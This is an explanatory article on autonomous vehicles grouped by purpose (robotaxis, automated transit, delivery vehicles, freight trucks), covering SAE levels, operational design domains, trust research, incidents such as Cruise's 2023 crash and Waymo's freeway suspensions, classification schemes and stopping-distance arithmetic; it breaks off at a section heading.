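# Autonomous vehicles by purpose: why robotaxis, transit, delivery vehicles and freight trucks need different grounds for trust

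## What does a reader need to know about driverless vehicles and trust?

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself using hardware and software, while no person, aboard or elsewhere, has the job of driving it. Robotaxis carry one party of passengers on request. Transit vehicles carry strangers together along a route, delivery vehicles bring goods to a door, and freight trucks haul trailers between depots. By late 2026 the public could buy rides in driverless cars in the United States and China, and driverless trucks were hauling freight in Texas.

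Anyone who rides in a driverless vehicle, sends cargo in it or crosses the road in front of it accepts a risk they cannot control. Whether they are right to accept it depends on what that vehicle can do, on which roads, and who is responsible for it. Engineers supplied most of the terms for automated driving, but the terms for trust are older and come from psychology and management research.

### Who does the driving

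Nearly everyone in the field uses a scale from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, sorts automation into six levels according to who does each part of driving. The parts are controlling steering and speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, and the fallback. The fallback is taking over, or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, when something breaks or conditions go beyond what the system can handle.

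| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Within limits |
| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Within limits |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Within limits |
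| 4 | High | System | System | System | Within limits |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on, and engineers call it an automated driving system. At Level 3, the person behind the wheel may look away from the road but must respond to an alert within seconds. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, describes this as the driver assisting the machine. He considers Level 3 a transitional step that is perhaps necessary but not desirable, partly because J3016 does not specify what should happen when the driver does not respond.

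At Level 4 that problem goes away, because the system handles its own failures. A Level 4 car may still prompt somebody to take the wheel, for instance when the motorway ends, but if that person is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the same terms, separates trips on which you must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety", as at Level 3, from trips on which you must do so "in order to reach your destination", as at Level 4.

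Robotaxis, driverless shuttles, delivery vans and driverless trucks all operate at Level 4. The robotaxi companies keep to mapped service areas, so none of them operates at Level 5. A driver using Level 2 cruise control on a motorway can trust it a little, keep watching, and brake when it errs. A Level 4 passenger can't supervise the vehicle in this way and has to decide whether to trust it before getting in.

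The level number itself gives little reason for trust, though. It applies to a feature while that feature is on, not to the vehicle as a whole, a point that Fernández Llorca says people commonly miss. It also doesn't measure safety, since a campus shuttle at walking pace and a 65 mph truck can both be Level 4. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International states that observers cannot derive it from testing, because it records how the maker designed the system and what role the maker gave to the human. "Level 4" on a company's website is therefore a statement of intent. The wording may also change, because the document's international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the status "to be revised".

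### Limits, stops and help from a distance

The operational design domain, or ODD, of a Level 4 system is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times and traffic in which its makers designed it to work. Several standards bodies publish formal codes for describing one. In California in 2026, for example, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took its cars off the freeways for more than two months. People could still hail a car, but it kept to surface streets. The cars were at Level 4 throughout, but they could use fewer roads during the pause. Riders seem to have noticed the change. Using the state regulator's data, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, put weekly rides in July and August about 9% below June's rate, followed by a jump of roughly 24% in September, after freeway access had begun to return.

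When a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue its trip safely, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. SAE International gives the example of a car that has a failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, pulls on to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Stopping in the lane can also qualify. The least risky option depends on the situation, and Fernández Llorca lists the lack of any definition of acceptable risk as one of the well-known problems with SAE's scheme.

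On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, struck a pedestrian whom a human driver had just knocked into its path. The software classified the impact as a side collision, and the car made the textbook response of pulling toward the edge of the road, dragging the woman about 20 feet. Stopping immediately would have been safer.

Remote assistance covers the milder cases, where nothing has broken but the system cannot work out how to proceed. A person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice, while the system keeps doing all the driving. In SAE International's example, a car stops before an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and clears the car to proceed. A person who steers and brakes from afar is driving the car remotely, which SAE International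 does not count as automation.

Remote help is routine. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote team dealt with 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The cars drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter, and the rate of stops per mile stayed the same. People are still part of how these services work, so trusting a robotaxi also means trusting its remote team.

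Vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, lets a vehicle exchange messages directly with other vehicles, road equipment, pedestrians' devices or a network. It can supply information about things beyond the range or line of sight of the vehicle's own sensors, and Fernández Llorca expects the higher levels of automation to need it.

### What it means to trust a machine

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Most later research on the subject starts from this definition. Without both conditions, a person has no need for trust. Because trust is an attitude, it can differ from behaviour. Someone who boards a driverless shuttle because no other bus runs after ten relies on it but may not trust it at all.

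Lee and See had in mind people who work with automation and can choose when to use it. A robotaxi passenger fits that description reasonably well. A cyclist beside the robotaxi does not, because the cyclist did not choose it and it is not helping the cyclist achieve a goal. This is a large gap for driverless vehicles, which often drive without passengers. Hubbard found that 47.9% of the 33.3 million miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, so everyone exposed to the cars on those miles was outside them. This section therefore uses a broader definition of trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on a vehicle, or to be exposed to it, when it could do harm.

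The idea of trust as willingness comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), whose *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* was about people at work, such as a manager and a subordinate. They argued that people judge whether someone is trustworthy by that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be hopeless with clients. Benevolence is the belief that the other person wishes you well, apart from any benefit to themselves. Integrity is the belief that they keep to principles you accept.

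Ability applies easily to vehicles, and a vehicle's ODD plays roughly the same role as an analyst's domain. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, since software has no goodwill or principles. Lee and See recast the grounds as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For a commercial fleet, it is simpler to attribute benevolence and integrity to the company. In Cruise's case, the dragging was a failure of ability, but the company also appears to have withheld details of the crash from California's regulators, which is a failure of integrity that a software update cannot fix. The state took away Cruise's permission to run without drivers, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars.

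Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed experiments on trust in automation and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust comes from a person's age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how risky the task looks, how busy the person is, or what mood they are in. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of the system, first by reputation and then by using it. A commuter who takes a robotaxi every morning builds learned trust with each ride, while someone who meets a driverless truck on the motorway twice a year has little to go on besides disposition and the news.

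A person's trust in a driverless vehicle may not match its trustworthiness, which is how far the vehicle and its operator merit reliance. People may misjudge the ability, benevolence or integrity of either one. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. A campaign that only makes people more comfortable can therefore do harm if the vehicle was not good enough to begin with.

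The standard case of overtrust is from Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself at night, struck and killed a woman who was crossing the street. The safety driver, whose whole job was to watch the road, was watching videos and relying on the car far more than its abilities justified. People can close such a gap by trusting the vehicle less or by making it more trustworthy. Uber later did some of the second by restarting its tests only in daylight and at lower speeds, which narrowed the car's operational design domain (ODD).

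Undertrust is harder to detect because its harm comes from trips that people didn't take. For example, a tired person might drive home at one in the morning because an empty driver's seat frightens them, even though a robotaxi would have been safer that night.

A dispute over trucks shows how hard it can be to tell undertrust from justified caution. Aurora (2025) announced that it had closed its safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and had begun regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. A couple of weeks later Paccar, a truck manufacturer, asked for an observer to go back into the cab, according to TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). If Aurora's safety case was sound, Paccar undertrusted the system and the observer was an unnecessary expense. If Paccar had good grounds for doubt,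 its trust was calibrated and Aurora trusted the system too much. Trust is hardest to calibrate when a vehicle is new, because there is the least evidence about it, and at launch Aurora's trucks had covered only a little over 1,200 miles without a driver, too few to settle the question.

Lee and See add that trust should also be specific, meaning that it attaches to the particular part or function that has earned it. A person who has had fifty smooth robotaxi rides has good grounds for trusting that company's cars on those streets, but those rides give very little reason to trust a 36-tonne truck at night, even one marketed as "Level 4".

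### What was running in late 2026

Robotaxis were furthest along. Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing it to 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, by Hubbard's figures. Tesla had started mixing cars without a supervisor into its service in January, on a limited basis. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had been running cars without staff aboard across most of Wuhan since 2024, and Pony.ai and WeRide also ran robotaxi services.

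Driverless shuttles were further behind and had mostly appeared in trials, running at low speed on fixed routes with marked stops. They had room for six to ten people. Starship Technologies began paid delivery by sidewalk robot in 2018, before most robotaxi services started.

Driverless freight was restarting in July 2026, when Aurora brought out a second generation of trucks that needed no human in the cab. They were built on tractors from International Motors, and TTNews reported a target of 200 of them by the end of the year. Aurora's system had by then covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, while Waymo's cars drove about that far in California every 29 hours.

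## How can autonomous vehicles be sorted by purpose, and where does the sorting fail?

Most autonomous vehicles running in late 2026 can be sorted by whether they carry people or goods, and by whether a trip serves one customer, several customers at once, or a business. The customer is whoever ordered the ride or the goods, even if somebody else pays the operator.

| | One customer | Several at once | A business |
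|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Robotaxi | Automated transit | (no separate class) |
| **Goods** | Sidewalk delivery robot | Road delivery vehicle | Driverless truck |

Waymo and WeRide both run robotaxis, but WeRide also runs small driverless buses, which count as automated transit. Starship's sidewalk robots deliver one order at a time, Neolix's cargo pods share Chinese roads with ordinary traffic, and Aurora's trucks haul freight for other companies. A shuttle that a firm hires to move its staff around a campus could fill the blank box, but its passengers would ride together, so it makes sense to count it as transit.

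Machine size explains the goods row. In the master's thesis *Véhicules de livraison autonomes*, Touami (2020) catalogued delivery projects around the world from more than a hundred sources. Sidewalk robots typically carried between 10 and 36 kg and had room for one parcel. Road vehicles could hold several orders in separate compartments and deliver them on one round.

This row fails quite easily, though. Nuro, a Californian company, used a driverless pod to deliver pizzas for Domino's in Houston. A pod carrying a single pizza serves one customer, so the two questions put it with the sidewalk robots, even though it drove among cars at up to 40 km/h. Goods vehicles therefore also need to be sorted by whether they use the road or the sidewalk.

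### How others have sorted them

S&P Global's *Evolution of Autonomous Vehicle Use Cases* (2020) starts from the same distinction between moving people and moving goods. People travel to do something, such as commuting or shopping, while goods move according to the needs of a supply chain. The report came after the optimism of 2017 and 2018 had faded, when companies were looking for the easiest jobs to automate, and goods are in some ways easier to carry than people. It then divides people transport into personal vehicles and mass transit. Robotaxis fit neither category well, because the rider travels alone, as in a private car, but in a vehicle someone else owns, as on a bus.

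The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with Boston Consulting Group, sorts vehicles into four segments: personal vehicles, robotaxis and "roboshuttles", trucks, and special-purpose vehicles. It compares them by who owns them, where they drive and what benefit they bring. Robotaxis and shuttles share a segment because fleet companies own both and both work in towns and suburbs. That grouping is reasonable for the white paper's forecast of sales and deployment, but less helpful on trust, because robotaxi passengers, unlike shuttle passengers, choose who they ride with. The white paper also puts city distribution under trucks and has no segment for small delivery pods or sidewalk robots.

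The World Economic Forum wrote its *Taxonomy for Segmentation of Autonomous Delivery Vehicles and Personal Delivery Devices* (2020) because sidewalk robots sometimes use the road but motor vehicle rules do not cover them. The taxonomy defines automated delivery vehicles as those that drive on public roads and carry goods but no passengers. Personal delivery devices also carry goods but do not make full use of the road. In a companion article, *Ground robots are coming* (2020), the Forum warned regulators against letting small, slow devices clog fast streets or letting fast, heavy ones operate among pedestrians.

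The Forum then proposed to subdivide the devices by risk, as a function of speed and weight. These are sensible measures because they determine kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. A 36 kg sidewalk robot (the legal maximum in Idaho when Touami wrote) moving at 6 km/h has about 50 joules. A delivery pod at the limits of the American low-speed vehicle class, 1,361 kg and 40 km/h, has about 84,000 joules, nearly 1,700 times as much. A 36-tonne truck at 65 mph has about 180 times as much as the pod. Energy is only a rough guide to harm, since it leaves out how likely a collision is, but the number of orders on board is no guide to harm. For goods vehicles, the Forum's line between road and footpath is more useful than a count of customers.

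American officials drew nearly the same line a year later. *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* (2021), from AAMVA, the association of motor vehicle administrators in the United States and Canada, treats a delivery vehicle as a motor vehicle like any other. A personal delivery device carries goods along the ground, drives itself or takes remote commands, and falls outside the definition of a motor vehicle. Even this line is blurry. AAMVA advised that a device on the road at less than 10 mph should keep to the shoulder and face traffic, as a pedestrian would, while a faster one should travel with traffic, like a bicycle. Touami's catalogue also includes Refraction AI's REV1, which could use either the cycle lane or the road.

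Touami's own typology covers only urban deliveries, but in more detail than the others. It sorts machines by the infrastructure they use, their level of automation, speed, size and load. The categories are two kinds of drone, sidewalk robots, "follower" robots that carry up to 300 kg behind a delivery worker, low-speed road robots such as Nuro's, and high-speed road robots that travel at up to 80 km/h, which companies such as Gatik build from ordinary vans and trucks. Sidewalk robots were the most numerous, which Touami attributed to lighter regulation.

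She then sorted the jobs separately, into eight delivery scenarios, and the two lists do not match one to one. The same sidewalk robot can set out from a local shop, from a cargo bike, or from a van that parks within about three kilometres of the customers, releases its robots and waits for them to come back. Buldeo Rai and Touami (2020), in *E-commerce*, describe a Mercedes-Benz van of this type that was itself meant to be autonomous. One parcel would then travel in a road delivery vehicle and in a sidewalk robot on its way to a single door. The purpose is the same throughout, but the people at risk change when the robot rolls down the ramp. (Touami's scheme also exists in English, as *Typology of Autonomous Vehicles for Urban Deliveries* and *Typology of Autonomous Vehicles Scenarios for Urban Deliveries*, although the latter attaches the Mercedes-Benz example to the wrong scenario.)

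### The trouble with "shared"

Researchers and companies often write about "shared autonomous vehicles" as if they were another class, but "shared" has two meanings. People can use a vehicle in turn, as they do a hire car, or ride in it together, as they do on a bus. Robotaxis are shared in the first sense, and shuttles in both.

The World Economic Forum's 2025 white paper uses "shared" only for rides that people take together, which it reports most robotaxi operators do not offer. It forecasts more empty miles and more congestion if robotaxis mainly carry single riders, so a city that welcomes "shared vehicles" to reduce traffic might get more of it. The word is also ambiguous in surveys. If researchers ask people whether they would trust a shared autonomous vehicle, some will picture riding alone and others riding with a stranger at night, so the average answer does not measure trust in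 either kind of ride.

"Shared" is a poor name for a purpose because it mostly describes who owns a vehicle and how intensively they use it. Goods vehicles can be shared too. A delivery pod with six compartments serves six households at once, and a trailer may hold freight from several shippers. The word reliably excludes little except a private car that nobody lends out. A private Level 4 car would fall into the same category as a robotaxi, since it carries people and serves one customer, but the Forum expects only around 4% of new cars sold in 2035 to have Level 4 features.

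### Cases that do not fit

Nuro is hard to sort by purpose because it changed its purpose but kept its driving system. Its R2 pod had no room for people and was slow enough to count as a low-speed vehicle. During the 2020 lockdowns it took food and medical supplies to makeshift treatment sites in Sacramento and San Mateo. Buldeo Rai and Touami note that the company earned nothing from this but gained experience on empty roads. Many firms were then moving from ride-hailing into delivery. Nuro later moved the other way, announcing in September 2024 that it would license its system, the Nuro Driver, to carmakers and mobility companies, and that the system would drive passenger vehicles for the first time (Nuro, 2024).

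The passenger vehicle is a Lucid Gravity, a large electric SUV, for a service that Uber will sell. Uber gave up its own self-driving programme after the death in Arizona, according to Maxwell's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the partners announced that they had begun testing in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody in the driver's seat. Employees are due to ride first, and according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) the public should follow in the first quarter of 2027.

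Nuro's move from grocery delivery to robotaxis changed most of what matters for trust. The new vehicle can go faster, with a test permit that allows up to 45 mph, day or night, in two counties, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis* (2026). It will also carry passengers, who can be hurt. Nuro used to sell its services to grocers such as Kroger, and now it has to satisfy Uber and a carmaker.

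California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already allowed Nuro to run driverless deliveries, and it updated the company's permit to cover the Lucid, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. To carry passengers, Nuro also needed a permit from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. That permit covered only trips with a safety driver on board, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*, and neither permit let Nuro charge the public for rides.

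So it is better to classify services than companies or their software. Avride, based in Austin, is an even clearer example, because it runs robotaxis and sidewalk robots at the same time and uses some of the same software in both. Nuro's years of deliveries may well be evidence of how its system behaves around pedestrians, but they can't show whether it will choose a safe place to let a passenger out, because those deliveries carried no passengers.

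Conversely, a robotaxi can carry parcels. During the lockdown, Pony.ai used ten robotaxis in Irvine, California, to deliver orders for the online retailer Yumibay, and Waymo's minivans carried parcels between UPS shops and sorting centres. Touami counts the Waymo minivans as delivery vehicles because of how they were used. They would not qualify under AAMVA's definition, which covers only vehicles that are designed to deliver goods and carry no people.

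Sorting autonomous vehicles by their use on each trip seems the better choice. A parcel run carries nobody who could be hurt, and a shop pays for it. If a passenger gets in and the parcel stays in the boot, it becomes a robotaxi trip, because injuring the passenger would be worse than damaging the parcel.

Sorting by trip leaves one odd case, because Waymo's cars drive many miles with neither people nor goods aboard. It makes sense to count those miles as part of the robotaxi service because the car is usually heading to or from a rider, even though the people at risk are the same as for a delivery van.

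A pooled van is harder to classify. A transit agency might hire a company to run six-seat driverless vans, which people book by phone and share with others going the same way. The booking works like a robotaxi's, and when only one person is aboard, the trip looks like a robotaxi's too. It is still transit, because a stranger may get on at the next corner and the passenger has no say in it, and because the agency is responsible for the service, whoever owns the vans.

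If a robotaxi company, rather than a transit agency, offers the same pooled ride in its own app at a discount, passengers still ride with strangers and without staff, but no public body has promised them anything. The service is transit by the two questions but a robotaxi by who pays and who is accountable. The sorting doesn't resolve this case, and any safety plan for it would have to borrow from both classes.

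The last case is a truck that never leaves a yard. It moves goods for a business, so it falls in the same category as an Aurora truck on the interstate. But the people near it are site workers, the site owner controls who comes in, and the rules for public roads mostly don't apply. In 2025, the World Economic Forum rated closed sites as the best place for driverless trucks, because the area is mapped and monitored and the tasks repeat. The Forum's own sorting is somewhat inconsistent, since its white paper lists trucks in mines and on farms as one of five uses for autonomous trucks, but elsewhere gives mining and agriculture as examples of special-purpose vehicles, a different segment.

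The simplest fix is to limit the freight truck class to trucks on public roads. A tractor unit that moves trailers around a port changes class when it drives out of the gate, and what its owner learned about its safety inside the port is only partly relevant outside.

### What purpose settles and what it leaves open

With those repairs, you can use a vehicle's purpose to identify who it puts at risk. Robotaxis and shuttles can hurt their own passengers, and shuttle passengers may also hurt each other. The people put at risk by delivery vehicles and trucks are almost all outside the vehicle, including the staff who load the trucks. You can also use purpose to identify roughly who pays, and therefore who can stop using the service if they lose confidence, whether that is a rider, a transit agency, a retailer or a freight customer. Pedestrians don't pay for any of these services, so they can't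 cancel them.

Sorting by purpose also gives a first idea of which regulator will act. In California, the utilities commission gets involved when a vehicle carries passengers. Cities may regulate sidewalk robots, and AAMVA suggested letting local governments decide whether to allow them at all. But the details vary widely between countries and American states, and a legal class such as "low-speed vehicle" depends on a machine's weight and speed, whatever it carries.

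A vehicle's purpose is a poor guide to its maturity. Across its five truck uses, the Forum expects very different adoption. By 2035, it expects driverless trucks to make up nearly 30% of new American sales for medium-distance runs between hubs, but only about 2% for distribution within cities, where the driver also loads and unloads. To capture such differences, *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) gives each system a readiness level, modelled on NASA's scale for technology. It puts Waymo's service in San Francisco at level 9. A new robotaxi service would have the same purpose but might deserve a much lower level.

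Sorting vehicles by purpose also doesn't separate them by how hard the driving is. A robotaxi and a delivery van on the same San Francisco street meet the same cyclists, double-parked cars and fog, yet they belong to separate classes. Two shuttles can belong to the same class even though one circles a retirement village and the other crosses six lanes of traffic.

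## What makes one driving environment harder than another?

A shuttle that circles a retirement village and one that crosses six lanes of traffic have different operational design domains. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives engineers a common way to describe these domains by dividing them into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers the country or zone, the type of road, and the road's surface, edges, markings and signs. Environmental conditions cover weather and light, and dynamic elements are mostly other road users.

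The six-lane crossing has harder scenery, because the shuttle must cross more lanes, and harder dynamic elements, because the cars are fast. The parts also affect one another. For example, a camera that easily detects a lane marking at noon can miss it at dusk on wet tarmac.

### A one-line code

ISO 34503 is detailed enough for an engineer who is specifying a system for approval, but that detail makes it awkward for comparing one service with another. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters condensed it into a line of symbols. They kept the conditions that differ most between uses or that most affect what a vehicle can perceive and do, and dropped others, such as wind and temperature. Their code for Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco is:

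`4 | US | * | H+U | NR | v3 | onlySF | ADRL9`

The 4 is the SAE level, US is the country, and the asterisk stands for any mixture of road users. A "P" in its place would mean ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, and an "A" would mean automated vehicles only.

The road type comes next, with U for urban streets, C for country roads and S for special places such as parking garages. H is a motorway without construction sites, while H+ adds construction sites, slip roads and service areas. NR means the cars drive at night as well as by day, and on wet roads as well as dry ones. An "I" would add ice and snow, and an "F" would add fog. The speed classes v0 to v4 have ceilings of 7, 12, 25, 60 and 130 km/h, so v3 means below 60 km/h.

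The seventh place is for any limit that doesn't fit elsewhere. The last place gives the readiness level. At level 6, a company demonstrates a real vehicle with a safety driver. At level 7, it validates the system in its intended domain, still with a safety driver, and at level 8 it has approval. Level 9 is commercial use without a safety driver.

The difference between H and H+ decides whether a car can do without a driver. Mercedes-Benz sells a Level 3 motorway system that the code marks H. When the three researchers tried it, it needed another vehicle to follow, and it handed control back to the driver before construction sites and whenever it detected wet roads, cold or glare. A Level 4 car has nobody to hand control to, so it has to be able to leave the motorway and park. The researchers therefore concluded that a Level 4 system with only an H makes no sense.

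Waymo paused its freeway service in California over the summer after videos appeared in May 2026 of its cars driving into construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company recalled its software, updated it to handle roadworks and emergency closures better, and was about to return at the end of July.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and another had tried to pass police officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar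 Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The state had to remove the freeway, which leaves U. Cutting H+ back to H would not have fixed the problem, because roadworks can appear overnight and a car already on the freeway has to cope with them.

### Bringing the codes up to date

Other symbols in Waymo's code needed changing too. The v3 never suited a service that includes freeways, where traffic moves much faster than 60 km/h. The H+ was premature, because Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, more than a year after the code appeared. The "onlySF" is out of date. By August 2026 both state regulators had approved service across the rest of the Bay Area, in Sacramento, and from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, although the company planned to expand gradually (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future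 Service to Entire Bay Area*).

The R for wet roads also overstates what the service can handle. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that heavy rain and flooding made Waymo suspend its Bay Area service on 18 November. Five days later, ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported, Waymo paused rides again ahead of Thanksgiving storms. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters had already acknowledged that their code could not describe a system fit for light rain but not for heavy rain, though its free field can hold such a limit for now. It's harder to see why they left out the F for fog, since the service runs round the clock in a city known for it.

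Their hypothetical truck would run without a driver, day and night, between hubs in the southern United States, where it would meet rain but no ice. They gave it a readiness of 6 because companies such as Torc were still running pilots. Aurora has since built a very similar truck. Aurora (2025) told investors that it had validated driverless operation at night in July 2025, and *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* lists ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona and adds fog to the operating conditions.

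Aurora's readiness level depends on whether the observer Paccar wanted in the cab counts as a safety driver. The observer never drives, so the first trucks arguably reached level 9 in 2025, though a sceptic would have said level 8. The second-generation trucks run without an observer, so the question doesn't arise for them.

| Service | Level | Country | Road users | Roads | Weather and light | Speed | Extra limits | Readiness |
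|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 code | 4 | US | Any | H+U | NR | v3 | San Francisco only | 9 |
| Waymo on Bay Area streets, late November 2026 | 4 | US | Any | U | NR | v3 | Service area; no severe storms | 9 |
| Highway truck, 2024 code | 4 | US | Any | H+ | NR | v4 | None given | 6 |
| Aurora's trucks, late 2026 | 4 | US | Any | H+ | NRF | v4 | Ten routes | 9 |
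| Illustrative shuttle | 4 | DE | Any | U | LR | v2 | Fixed route, marked stops | 7 |
| Illustrative sidewalk robot | 4 | US | Any | No symbol | NR | v0 | One neighbourhood | 9 |

Waymo's freeway driving would need its own row. The company planned to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car, which puts it at level 7 at best. The same car is therefore at 9 on streets and at most 7 on freeways, so a readiness level is only meaningful for a stated domain. The scale also stops at 9, so Aurora's few hundred thousand driverless miles get the same rating as Waymo's total of well over 100 million.

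The last two rows are made-up examples. The German shuttle runs by day (the L), in rain, at under 25 km/h, with an attendant who can take over. The code describes it well. The sidewalk robot moves at walking pace and delivers for paying customers with nobody beside it, and the code has no road type for a footpath. The nearest is S, the symbol for parking garages, but using it would make the robot's code almost the same as `4 | * | * | S | * | v0`, the code for a car that parks itself in a garage open to pedestrians, even though the car weighs about fifty times as much as the robot.

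The code has no symbol for a vehicle's mass or for who is on board. A shuttle with eight passengers and a pod carrying food would be coded identically if they drove the same street at the same speed. The three researchers wanted to compare what systems can perceive and handle, and the omission does no harm there. It matters a great deal for trust, though, because it leaves out what happens when a system gets something wrong.

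### Speed, weight and stopping distance

Kinetic energy fills part of the gap. The table below gives the kinetic energy and stopping distance of typical vehicles on a dry road, with masses, speeds and braking rates assumed for illustration.

Stopping distance has two parts. The vehicle first covers some ground before the brakes bite, which is its speed times the delay, here half a second. Then it covers more while slowing down, which is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate:

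d = v × t + v² / 2a

For a truck at 105 km/h (29.2 metres per second), the first part is about 15 m and the second is 85 m.

| Vehicle | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy | Braking rate | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk robot | 40 kg | 6 km/h | 56 J | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| Robotaxi on a street | 2.2 t | 50 km/h | 0.2 MJ | 7 m/s² | 21 m |
| Robotaxi on a freeway | 2.2 t | 105 km/h | 0.9 MJ | 7 m/s² | 75 m |
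| Bus | 18 t | 40 km/h | 1.1 MJ | 2.5 m/s² | 30 m |
| Highway truck | 36 t | 105 km/h | 15 MJ | 5 m/s² | 100 m |

The bus brakes gently here because some of its passengers may be standing. At twice the rate it would stop in about 18 m.

A vehicle has to detect an obstacle from further away than its stopping distance, because it keeps moving while it works out what the obstacle is. At 105 km/h it travels 29 m each second. A truck at that speed that takes two seconds to tell a stalled car from a shadow needs to see nearly 160 m ahead, or more than 240 m if a wet road halves its braking. The sidewalk robot travels less than 2 m each second, so sensors that reach across a room could be enough.

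This is why a construction zone is much worse on a freeway. Suppose a robotaxi recognises traffic cones when it is 40 m away. On a street at 50 km/h, it stops with nearly half that distance to spare. On a freeway at 105 km/h, braking just as hard, it is still travelling at about 80 km/h when it reaches the cones, and people may be working behind them.

### Perrone's complexity scores

*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) is the most explicit attempt to rank the domains. It forecasts when each kind of vehicle will become commonplace. Perrone founded and runs Perrone Robotics, an autonomy company, so he has a commercial interest in which vehicles look feasible. One input to the forecast is a complexity factor, a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1: weather (weight 0.3), traffic density (0.25), road complexity (0.25)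 and speed range (0.2). A vehicle that drives only in fair weather scores 0.2 for weather, and one that drives in all weather scores 1.

Perrone's factors are 1 for private cars, 0.9 for robotaxis, 0.5 for shuttles, fixed-route buses and delivery vans, 0.4 for highway trucks and 0.2 for vehicles in mines and on industrial sites. He chose these values rather than measuring them, and he says his parameters are only meant to give rough estimates.

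They don't fit his formula very well either. A truck that drives in all weathers at motorway speeds gets 0.3 for weather and close to 0.2 for speed, so it scores about 0.5 before counting traffic or road layout. Also, the weights add up to 1, so no domain can score more than 1, yet he suggests that dense and chaotic city traffic might. The ranking is best read as the informed opinion of somebody who builds these systems. It is a common opinion. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, recalls that many people once expected highways to be easier to automate than city streets.

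Perrone also measures complexity by counting the moving objects that a vehicle must plan around at once. He assumes 25 for a highway truck, 35 for a shuttle, 55 for a robotaxi and 60 for a private car. If a computer searched for the best joint plan by brute force, each extra object would double the work, so every tenth of a second the truck would need about 34 million operations and the robotaxi about 36 quadrillion.

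Real vehicles don't plan like this, since most of the objects are too far away to matter, so Perrone reduces the totals. He still concludes that robotaxis would have to wait about 21 years from 2024 for on-board computers powerful enough to let them spread everywhere, though they have already made a lot of progress without such computers.

He treats severity separately, as the number of people killed in a fatal crash. He assumes 1 for private cars, delivery vans and fixed-route buses, 2 for robotaxis and for shuttles with purpose-built bodies, and 5 for trucks. The choice of 5 affects the result more than anything else in the model. The required test driving rises with severity to the power of 2.5, so a truck needs 56 times as much as a vehicle with a severity of 1, and its low complexity score reduces that by only 60%.

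The resulting forecasts are strange, with delivery vans and fixed-route buses in full commercial service by 2028, robotaxis by 2051 and highway trucks by 2138. Perrone concedes that the model may be too conservative about trucks, or that trucks may need something drastic, such as their own lanes.

### Why robotaxis came before trucks

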